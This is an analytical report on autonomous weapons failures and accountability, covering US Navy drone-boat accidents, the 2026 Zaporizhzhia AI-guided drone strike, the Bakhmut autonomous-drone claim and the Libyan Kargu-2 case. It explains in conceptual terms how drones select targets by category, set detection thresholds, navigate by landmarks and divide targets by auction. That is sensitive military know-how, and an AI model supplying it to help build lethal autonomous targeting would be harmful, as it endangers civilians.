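Several faults would fit the Navy's phrase "inadvertent command". An operator might have picked the wrong boat from a list on a screen. A technician might have sent a live order while believing the system was in simulation. Or the controller might have stored an old order and carried it out when the connection came back. People would call the first two human error and the third a software failure. In all three cases, design or procedure also failed, because a remote order could still start the engine of a boat on a tow line with a man just ahead of it.

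The collision took at least two failures, as one boat stalled and another kept going at speed towards it. Reuters did not report whether software or a remote operator was steering the second boat, so it is unclear whether machine perception failed to recognise an obstacle or had not been set up to look for one. The people running the test also had a chance to prevent the collision by halting every other boat as soon as the first one stalled, but they were busy with the software fault, much as a Patriot battery's crew may be busy with one track while another approaches.

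### Safe defaults and emergency stops

A safe default is the state a machine goes into when its orders are missing, contradictory or out of date. A boat under tow should default to a state in which its engine cannot start. The surest way to do this is with a physical switch on the hull that disconnects the starter until someone turns it back by hand, once the tow line is off. While the starter is disconnected, no message from a person or a program can start the engine.

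An emergency stop is for a machine that is already moving. It should have its own radio link and its own circuit to cut the ignition or fuel, because a stop command that passes through the faulty software may never reach the engine. Even a stop button that worked perfectly might not have saved the support boat. If the drone boat was ten metres behind and accelerating relative to it at 2 metres per second squared, somebody would have had just over three seconds to notice the problem, understand it and press the button before the drone boat caught up.

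In July the operator had more time to react, but the boat was moving faster. A GARC covers about 11 metres a second at its cruising speed of 22 knots and about 21 at its top speed of 40 knots. If the operator took five seconds to react, the boat would travel between 55 and 105 metres before the engine cut out, and then coast further. The operator therefore had to stop the second boat when the first one stalled, well before the two were close.

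Choosing a default is harder at sea than on a factory floor, where cutting the power usually makes a machine harmless.

| Default when orders stop | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last course and speed | The link drops for a second | Something lies ahead |
| Cut the engine | People or boats are close in front | The boat is in another vessel's path |
| Hold position under power | Wind or current would carry the boat ashore | The fault is in the engine controls |
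| Return to a set point | The link is gone for good | Other boats lie on the way back |

In May 2025, before either accident, the Navy was launching 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril, when many of them went idle at once. According to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and drifted, becoming a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen.

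Idling was a better response than speeding off on a bad order, and the designers may have intended it. But the idle boats were unlit or barely controllable obstacles, and a fast boat could have hit one of them, causing the kind of collision that happened two months later, in July.

An independent stop is also a weakness in war, because an enemy who can imitate its signal can halt the whole attack. Designers may therefore remove it from boats built for one-way attacks, or set those boats to carry on when they lose contact. Tests with the stop fitted would then give little evidence about how safely the boats behave without it.

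### The case for failing in tests

The Navy said its personnel had handled the May exercise safely, but four sailors disagreed in a routine follow-up report that the Journal saw. They complained of safety violations and misleading guidance from Anduril, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. Sailors rarely write such warnings in routine reports, which gives this one some weight, but the few phrases quoted do not show what the risk was.

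The Journal's article appeared on 27 November 2025, amid reports of other failures. Reuters reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests that month. One fell 2.4 kilometres at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. In January an Anduril Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, had spun out of control at an Army training area in Germany.

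Anduril replied that "we do fail … a lot", and that it does so on purpose. More than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. The company accused journalists of picking out a handful of bad days. It said the boats had needed towing because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises that join systems built on different assumptions are the right place to find such faults.

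There is a sound statistical case for this. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A fault that appears once in 200 runs has only a 39% chance of showing up in 100 tests, and engineers need about 600 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. A company that reports no failures may therefore have tested too little. Faults in how two suppliers' products work together are especially hard to find without such tests, since neither supplier has the whole system in its laboratory.

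Anduril's best example is an Altius trial. During routine checks at a separate site, its staff found that a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. They paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. By the company's account, bystanders were not in danger and nobody was relying on the weapon yet.

The June boat test fell short of that standard. The captain was within reach of a boat whose behaviour the test was meant to establish, so he was exposed to faults that no one had found yet. The accident also happened in a marina, on the way to the water, when the crew had less reason to be on guard than during a high-speed run. The safety review afterwards was the right response, but it is hard to tell how much the Navy learned from it. A second BlackSea boat was in an accident within weeks, possibly because of a different fault.

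The number of tests is also a poor measure of how serious the failures are. Thousands of successful flights do not make a drone boat with a live engine less dangerous to people in front of it. Anduril's total also leaves out how often each product failed and how many of the tests involved another company's hardware.

### When the schedule overtakes the tests

Learning by failure works only if a weapon is fixed before soldiers and sailors have to rely on it. By August 2025 BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs, according to the Maritime Executive, and was building dozens a month. At 30 boats a month, a fault that takes four months to find and fix is built into another 120 boats, all of which may fail in the same way.

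The Pentagon had set itself a tight timetable. Its $1 billion Replicator programme, begun in 2023, aimed to buy thousands of air and sea drones and the software to control them. Officials were due to announce the first systems in August 2025, the month after the collision. In April the Navy's drone boat procurement office had praised a demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's boats as "a major step forward". Four people told Reuters that by August the office was under review because of setbacks and could be shut down. An office facing possible closure has a strong incentive to show results. T.X. Hammes of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think-tank, said the Navy was used to taking years over a decision and now had to move fast.

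Anadolu Agency's *US sea drones enter combat* reports that the Navy awarded Saronic a $392 million production contract for the Corsair on 8 December 2025. About five months earlier, a Corsair had apparently stalled in front of a GARC. The Navy Secretary, John Phelan, praised the move from prototype to production in under a year. Five months may be plenty of time to fix a stall, and none of this proves that anyone skipped a test, but the quick move to production isn't evidence that the fix worked.

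The GARC is a more worrying case because the Navy was using it in a war zone while tests were still turning up serious faults. *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) reported on 26 March that the United States was using drone speedboats on patrols in its operations against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's copy of the article adds, citing a source briefed on the matter, that a GARC had become inoperable in recent weeks during another failed test in the Middle East. The decision to use the boat is easier to defend because a patrol boat that breaks down endangers fewer people than an armed one that goes out of control.

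Anduril answers such worries by arguing that "an 85 percent solution" today beats a perfect one that arrives too late. Ukraine's experience supports this argument. Russian jamming badly hampered Anduril's Altius and Ghost drones early in the war, and the company says the lessons its engineers learned there led to the redesigned Ghost X. Waiting would also have led to deaths. But the value of an 85 percent solution depends heavily on what happens in the other 15% of cases. A drone boat that stops short of its target is merely wasted, while one that turns into the ship that launched it may kill sailors. A commander cannot weigh these two risks without knowing how the boat tends to fail.

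The newsletter Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet* accepts that prototypes fail, but objects to a company selling its weapons as ready for battle and then defending them as work in progress when they go wrong. Soldiers who receive a product labelled finished will not take the precautions they would take with an experimental one.

### Trials and combat in 2026

The boats' record improved in 2026. In June a Corsair picked up two American helicopter pilots from the water near the Strait of Hormuz. On 12 July three Corsairs carrying explosives struck the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, which US Central Command called the first American combat use of sea drones. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) notes that Central Command, rather than the Navy, ran the strike, and that the video does not show the damage. Five days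 later a GARC with a warhead hit the hulk of USS *Peleliu* off Hawaii and left a large hole at the waterline, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026).

These events show that the boats can work, but there are far too few of them to show how often. A boat that failed 60% of the time would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding three times in a row. A strike on an enemy harbour also provides little evidence about the risk to friendly vessels nearby, which was the danger in both California accidents.

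Two other trials are more relevant to the link between suppliers. In December 2025 the American shipbuilder HII tested two boats developed with MetalCraft Marine and equipped with HII's own autonomy software. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* reports that the programme included government-led autonomy assessments and tests in degraded conditions, and that the Defense Innovation Unit judged it a success. In October 2026 the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai announced that a 368-ton vessel had run the company's navigation software together with Anduril's Lattice off Long Beach, California. The Vanguard USA's *HD Hyundai and Anduril test autonomous USV off Long Beach* says the three-and-a-half-hour trial included emergency responses to engine malfunctions, while staff on shore watched in real time.

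Both accounts draw on the companies' own announcements. Still, rehearsing an engine failure is a better way to learn than waiting for one. Testers could also rehearse failures in the messages between programs by cutting the messages off, delaying them, or sending a start order to a boat on a tow line when nobody is in front of it.

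## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, apparently without any radio link through which a person could have stopped it. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August drew on the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who concluded that people had sent the drone to a petrol station and that its software had then selected the object to hit.

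### The strike

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia loads with explosives and crashes into targets. A pilot normally controls it by radio. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advised Ukraine's defence minister, warned on Facebook that Russia had begun using an AI version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quotes his warning that "a UAV detector no longer saves you". These detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, and the AI version sent none.

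According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One missed the station and flew into the wall of an apartment building, where it exploded close to people who had taken cover. Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting, had tried to run as the drone came towards her. She died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their injuries.

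Reports from the day differ on where the drone came down. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* relays a statement by the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, that a drone had hit the station's grounds that afternoon, damaging cars, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy. Fedorov gave the ages of the dead as 18 and 41, so he was probably describing the same explosion. Russian drones had been attacking the city's petrol stations since the morning, and officials may have combined several reports. The later version is more reliable because investigators had seven weeks to check it.

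### What the wreckage shows

Ukrainian officials showed the Times's reporters two Molniyas that had failed to explode. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells to students and developers. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for a control link. Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the photographs was its product. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that both drones came from earlier attacks, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

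The public has to rely on Ukrainian officials for information about that drone. They say its computer was unencrypted, so specialists could view the terrain images it used for navigation and read the code, which showed what kinds of objects its developers had trained it to attack, including propane tanks. Ukraine has an interest in exposing Russian crimes, but the description matches the drones that the reporters saw.

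The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. It is weaker evidence that software picked the target, because, as Rzeczpospolita notes, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The object categories make it more likely that the software chose the target, but they only show what the drone could do. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would have hit the same wall if the building stood in its way. To settle the matter, investigators would need a record of what the software detected in the last seconds of the flight.

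Experts describe the drone's autonomy differently. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, said that if the findings held up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said without qualification that "machines are making decisions to strike." As of late August, Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

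Bondar's "first" excludes soldiers, and ten Ukrainian drones had reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Lrytas' *Daugėja ženklų, kad rusai ėmėsi itin pavojingų dronų kūrimo* (2025) describes a similar Russian attack in 2025, in which seven drones with image-recognition computers struck civilian vehicles near a postal centre and people at a market in Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region. It was unclear whether Russia had meant to hit them or the software had mistaken them for something else.

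Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone was an autonomous weapon depends partly on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, people chose it and the software only chose which part to hit. The ICRC's test is whether the user knows the specific object that the weapon will strike. On the Ukrainian account, the operators knew which station they were attacking but not which tank the drone would hit, or what else nearby the software might mistake for a tank. By the ICRC's test, that makes the drone an autonomous weapon, though one with far less freedom than a drone that searches a whole city.

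### How a drone selects an object by category

Such a drone first has to reach the right area, and jamming often blocks satellite navigation. Its computer compares the camera's view with stored images of the ground, works out the drone's position from matching landmarks, and corrects its course. Beskrestnov says in Новини.LIVE's *Флеш* that the lights of main roads can serve as landmarks at night.

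Near the target, a neural network examines each video frame for objects. It gives each one a label, such as "propane tank" or "lorry", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software ignores objects that score below a threshold. It then selects a remaining object in a category on its target list, perhaps the one with the highest score, and steers towards it. Beskrestnov gives the example of a drone that follows a railway line until it finds a train, then attacks the locomotive. The software does not take account of bystanders unless its developers have also trained it to recognise people and break off the attack.

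The threshold matters because no detector separates tanks from other objects perfectly. Suppose developers test one on 100 pictures of propane tanks and 1,000 pictures of other things, such as vans, sheds and water tanks. A drone then flies over a neighbourhood that contains 2 propane tanks and 200 other objects. If the detector does as well in the air as it did in the test, the average results will be:

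| Threshold | Tanks found in the test | Other objects mistaken for tanks in the test | Correct detections in flight | False detections in flight | Share of detections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |
| 0.80 | 80 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 1.6 | 2 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 50 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 17% |

At the lowest threshold, the drone almost always finds a fuel tank, but most of its detections are false because other objects far outnumber tanks. Most of a Patriot battery's alarms can be false for the same reason when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles. Raising the threshold to 0.95 removes nearly all the false detections, but the detector then misses half the tanks. If the misses are independent, it will find neither tank on one flight in four. A high threshold doesn't make a one-way drone safe, because a drone that finds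 nothing still comes down somewhere with its explosives. An army that wants to burn fuel tanks and doesn't mind hitting a few sheds also has good reason to choose a low threshold.

These figures hold only if the neighbourhood resembles the test pictures. Suppose it has many round-topped delivery vans, which were missing from the pictures, so that 2 in 100 of the other objects score above 0.95 instead of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that residents have partly covered their tanks, so the detector finds only 20% of them. The drone will then make 10 false detections for every correct one. The share of detections that are false rises from 17% to 91%, with no change to the software or the threshold.

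Distribution shift of this kind may have occurred in Zaporizhzhia. If Kushnikov is right that the developers trained the drone in virtual reality, its training images may have lacked the dirt, shadows and clutter of a real forecourt. Rzeczpospolita reports that people in the city now put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. The sheets may protect a tank, but they could also send a drone towards whichever nearby object the software scores next highest. Armies can use similar tricks. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, warns in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that an enemy can use camouflage and other deception to distort what a weapon's software observes.

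### What the autonomy caused

The strike could have gone wrong when people chose the area, when the software selected an object, or when the drone flew toward it.

People chose to attack a petrol station beside flats, which would have endangered civilians whatever the weapon. A direct hit might have been worse than the miss. In June a drone had struck another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, setting liquefied gas tanks on fire and injuring an employee, according to UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region* (2026).

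The investigators think the drone was heading for propane tanks. If so, its software did not choose the wrong kind of object, because its developers had trained it to attack such tanks. There is no sign that the software mistook the apartment building or the people beside it for a tank, but only a record of its detections could rule that out.

The drone then failed to get round a building. The software may have steered straight at a tank without allowing for the wall in between, or the drone, a fixed-wing aircraft, may have been flying too fast to turn tightly enough. The first would be a failure of the autonomy, while the second could have happened with a human pilot too.

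Autonomy probably contributed more in two other ways. It meant that nobody could call off the attack the way the F-15E officer over Kosovo did. It also made the drone much harder to stop. Jamming can cut off an ordinary Molniya from its pilot, and detectors can warn people. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* says Ukrainian gun crews and electronic-warfare units downed 58 drones over Zaporizhzhia that day, some of them Molniyas. There is a fair chance that a radio-controlled drone would never have reached the petrol station. Ukraine shot down an AI Molniya within days of the strike, but had to use an interceptor drone to do it, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports.

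### Whether a pilot would have done better

A pilot with a working video link could have seen the apartment building, and perhaps the people beside it, and steered away if he wanted to spare them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites Beskrestnov's figure that first-person-view drones, which pilots fly through an onboard camera, caused 70% of the injuries to soldiers and civilians near Pokrovsk in 2025. The figure comes from a single unnamed medical facility and doesn't account for the number of flights, so it can't be used to determine which kind of drone is more dangerous per attack.

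Satellite guidance would be a simpler way to attack a propane tank, since the tank doesn't move and the attacker needs only its coordinates. Where jamming makes satellite guidance unreliable, terminal guidance would let an operator mark the tank on a screen before software took over the steering. The operator might notice a building in the way while marking it, but the software could still make the same steering error as a fully autonomous drone.

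Supporters of military AI argue, according to Rzeczpospolita, that an autonomous drone can reassess the scene until just before impact, whereas nobody can redirect an artillery shell. This is true, and a drone that broke off its attack when it detected civilians might well be safer than a shell. But the categories that Ukrainian experts described were things to attack, and a drone with only such a list can use the reassessment to improve its aim but has no basis for breaking off when civilians are present.

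### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine also relies heavily on AI guidance, mostly for the last seconds of an attack. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the number of strikes (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Ukrainian forces use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems for attacking targets, and over 200 companies in the country make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

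The announcement followed a trial that the ministry ran with Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, from the news site Censor.NET, gives the rules. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

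Three attempts are too few to establish how reliable a drone is. If it hits with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

A drone that misses half the time therefore has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time has a 78% chance. If all seven products had hit only 70% of the time, five or six would still have passed on average. The trial was a reasonable way to screen out products that don't work, but a commander can't tell from it whether one attack in twenty will miss or one in three.

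The published rules also measure only hits, with no penalty for locking on to the wrong vehicle. Testers could check for false locks by putting a tractor or an ambulance on the course. A false lock is less likely to kill civilians at the front than in a city, because fewer civilians are there, but the danger grows as soldiers use the same products near villages and roads.

The ministry says a human makes the decision to use AI. This could mean that a person picks each vehicle, or only that a person switches the system on. РБК-Україна's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026) reports that soldiers will decide on particular missions whether to use the function, which suggests the second meaning. The article is clearer about interceptor drones, where an operator locks on to the enemy drone before the software takes over. An attack drone that locks on to a vehicle no person picked is an autonomous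 weapon, even if its maker sells it as terminal guidance.

Ukraine is openly testing such weapons too. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Times that Ukrainian systems had selected fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea as targets, and that the tests had killed no civilians. Outsiders can't easily check his claims in occupied territory. But a depot away from housing would be a much more defensible test site than a city petrol station.

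### Accident, recklessness or intent

If the operators wanted to blow up propane tanks and the drone hit a wall instead, the three deaths were an accident in the sense that nobody intended them. The argument that the strike was deliberate rests on the choice of the petrol station. Irtafax reports that Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case for a violation of the laws of war combined with intentional murder. Russian drones hit petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia throughout 6 July, and a separate drone strike on a petrol station in the city killed one person and injured three, according to УНН's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026). Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones of another type attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. So many similar strikes make it unlikely that the target area was a mistake.

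This pattern is weaker evidence that Russia meant to kill the customers. Russia might argue that the stations supplied fuel to Ukrainian forces. A petrol station is a civilian object under the law of war unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. Even then, the attacker must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Russia has not said publicly what advantage it expected from this strike.

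The charge of recklessness is that Russia used an unproven weapon in a city. Minaiev believes the Russians are looking for errors in the technology to correct. Beskrestnov similarly says in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* that Russia uses the other type of drone to train its neural network. Neither man has shown Russian documents. But Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and said Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so their operators had probably had time to learn that some of them missed.

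The evidence best fits a deliberate attack on a petrol station by people who knew, or should have known, that the drone might hit the homes beside it. Unless the station was a lawful target and the attackers took proper precautions, this was misuse, even if they would have preferred the drone to hit a tank.

### Who could be held responsible

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that existing law is poorly suited to such a strike. The operators, he writes, "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law generally requires intent, and he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. The law of war also requires attackers to verify their targets, which is hard to do, or to prove afterwards, once a drone has lost contact.

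Others hold that whoever launches an autonomous weapon remains responsible for what it does and for the precautions taken beforehand. That view fits the Zaporizhzhia case fairly well. An artillery crew doesn't choose its victims individually either, and courts can still ask what the crew aimed at and what it knew. Here somebody programmed a flight to a petrol station in an inhabited city. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person intends a result if he knows it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing only that it might follow is usually not enough, so a murder charge could fail. Prosecutors could instead charge the people who ordered the strike with intentionally attacking a civilian object, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to kill Bubynets, Svirin or Karpiy. The Russian state is also responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, whichever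 officer gave the order.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument is stronger for a drone that searches a wide area for hours and hits something its users had no reason to expect, because the human decision would then be much less directly linked to the death than it was on 6 July.

The people involved in the Zaporizhzhia case may be harder to identify. Euromaidan Press cites a preliminary Ukrainian assessment that Russia's 50th Varyag brigade is the main operator of the AI Molniya, alongside a unit called Rubicon, but this does not show who launched the drone that killed the three civilians. A drone without a radio link sends no signals that could lead investigators to its crew. Beskrestnov also found that one captured Molniya carried a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the cover. Investigators could read the code this time because nobody had encrypted it, a mistake Russia can easily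 correct.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build such weapons to be liable. This makes good sense for developers who train software to attack propane tanks. Anthropic, an American AI company, has reported that Russian developers used AI to build attack-drone software. The case against Nvidia is weaker, because the company says it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, did not design it for military purposes and cannot track its products after selling them. The case would be much stronger against a reseller who knowingly supplied a Russian weapons maker.

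## Drone swarms and the attack near Bakhmut

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer said that ten drones, cut off from their operators, had killed Russian soldiers near the city of Bakhmut about two years earlier. Nobody has shown that the drones exchanged information and adjusted to one another, as drones in a swarm do, although some reports called them a swarm. The distinction matters for safety because drones in a swarm can pass mistakes to one another, so one wrong detection may lead to many wrong attacks.

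### The test near Bakhmut

The developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, co-owns the company Aero Center. He told the story at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the magazine New Scientist published it on 10 June. The magazine's headline presented the deaths as fact, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats the headline.

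According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and the drones were to attack whatever it found in the area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes an interview in which Kokhanovskyy said, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Nobody could watch the video or call off an attack. Piloted drones later surveyed the area, and Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

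Nearly all of this comes from Kokhanovskyy, who was not there. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports that a Ukrainian military unit ran the test, so he was passing on what others had told him. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom says no video of the attack exists. The piloted drones could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but artillery and ordinary drones were killing people on the same front. Without pictures from just before the test, it would be hard to tell which weapon had caused the damage.

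The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, while Glavnoe says it took place during counteroffensive operations. Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was on the offensive there.

Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story. Another article in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. But he was a guest at his own embassy's press event and had little to gain by inventing something that his government forbids. The deaths are less certain than the test itself, which is quite plausible because the Zaporizhzhia wreckage shows that a cheap drone can carry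 the necessary computer.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that a human still decides whether to strike. An officer from a drone regiment that took no part in the test told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

The claim that this was a "first" is weaker still. dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without human help. Vehicles usually have people in them, so one of these earlier attacks may well have killed someone. In April 2024, Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?* quoted the Ukrainian commander Yaroslav Honchar as saying that his country already conducted "fully robotic operations, without human intervention".

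### What could have gone wrong

Kokhanovskyy described a weapon that would kill everything it found. He didn't say whether its model could recognise a wounded soldier, a medic or someone trying to surrender, all of whom the law of war protects. No one watching the video could have spotted them. The survey afterwards counted what the drones had hit but could not show how often they had selected the wrong target.

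The drones could also have endangered Ukrainian troops. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, the military expert Roman Svitan describes "Terminator" as software that takes over when a drone loses contact. He says it poses no risk to friendly forces because it starts only when the drone is well past the point where it could return on its remaining battery.

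That protects the launch crew, but it depends on where the drone is when it starts searching. Suppose a drone starts its search after ten minutes of flight, whatever its location. At 30 km/h, it will have covered 5 km in still air but only 2.5 km against a 15 km/h headwind. In that headwind, it may start searching above its own side's trenches. A drone that navigates by landmarks would avoid this error, unless it mistook one landmark for another. Kokhanovskyy did not explain how his drones decided when to switch.

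Ukraine did not repeat the test on a larger scale, which Kokhanovskyy blames on the ban. Another reason may have been the modest result of two soldiers and a truck for ten drones. The British researcher Anthony King told New Scientist that human control is still more effective and more ethical, but a single test with no comparison group does not show whether piloted drones would have done better.

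### Whether the ten drones were a swarm

Small Wars Journal calls the drones a "small swarm" but doesn't describe any communication between them. Kokhanovskyy's remark about having no connection referred to the link to the operators, so it doesn't establish whether the drones communicated with one another. Drones can send one another short-range radio messages even when they are out of contact with people.

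The results of the attack also do not show whether the drones coordinated. If ten drones that could not communicate each picked one of three targets at random, there would be a 95% chance that every target got at least one drone, so uncoordinated drones could also have hit the two soldiers and the truck. Better evidence would be a log of messages between the drones, or footage of one turning away from a truck because another had already targeted it. Until such evidence appears, the attack is best described as ten autonomous weapons launched together.

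### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Five years earlier, many news outlets had announced another first. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive, begun in March 2020, in which the UN-recognised government's forces, with Turkish support, drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The Panel said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

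That passage supports less than the headlines claimed. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon attacked whom, and the phrase "remotely engaged" in the same sentence sounds more like a pilot was controlling the weapons. Their ability to attack without a link also doesn't show that they did so.

The Panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The passage mentions "significant casualties", but grammatically the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. James Vincent of The Verge, in an article that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, read the phrase as referring to Haftar's forces in general, but noted that the report never states outright that autonomous drones killed people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) makes the same point. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something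 About Autonomous Weapons* less carefully summarised the report as saying that Kargu-2 drones had struck a retreating column.

The head of STM, which makes the drone, said an operator has to press a button before it attacks, according to The EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish procurement chief İsmail Demir also denied that the drone attacks autonomously, but said it was technologically possible to give it that ability. But STM's own advertising described machine-learning software for attacking targets, including people. The denials are therefore fairly weak evidence about what the drone could do, though they may be right about how soldiers used it.

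Experts also disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst who was among the first to write about the passage, thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London, whose reading is closer to the text, accepted that the drone could work autonomously but saw no proof that it had. He also pointed out that howitzers and missiles were hitting the same forces.

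The independent source on Libya attributed no deaths to the drone, while the deaths claimed at Bakhmut were reported by someone close to the project and have not been independently checked. Neither case shows drones coordinating, although The Independent reported that STM advertises that 20 Kargus can work together. Kallenborn also noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software chooses the target, so investigators who have only the wreckage may never be able to tell which one did.

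### What coordination adds

Coordinated drones can share what they detect by sending each other short messages with the type of object, its position, the time and a confidence score. A drone behind a hill can then receive the position of a truck that only another drone can see. Comparing two views of the same object can also reveal mistakes. If each drone has a 10% chance of mistaking a tractor for an army truck, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that both do so is only 1%. But drones that use the same model and look from similar angles will tend to make the same mistake, so the chance that both are wrong could be close to 10%. Two Patriot batteries may have confirmed each other's error in a similar way in 2003.

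Coordination also lets drones divide up targets. One common method is an auction, in which each drone calculates a bid from the time and battery power it would need to attack a target and sends that bid to the others. The drone with the lowest bid takes the target. If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random, they will hit about 6.5 of them on average because some will choose the same one, whereas an auction can assign one drone to each target. If messages get lost, two drones may both go after the same target, or neither may.

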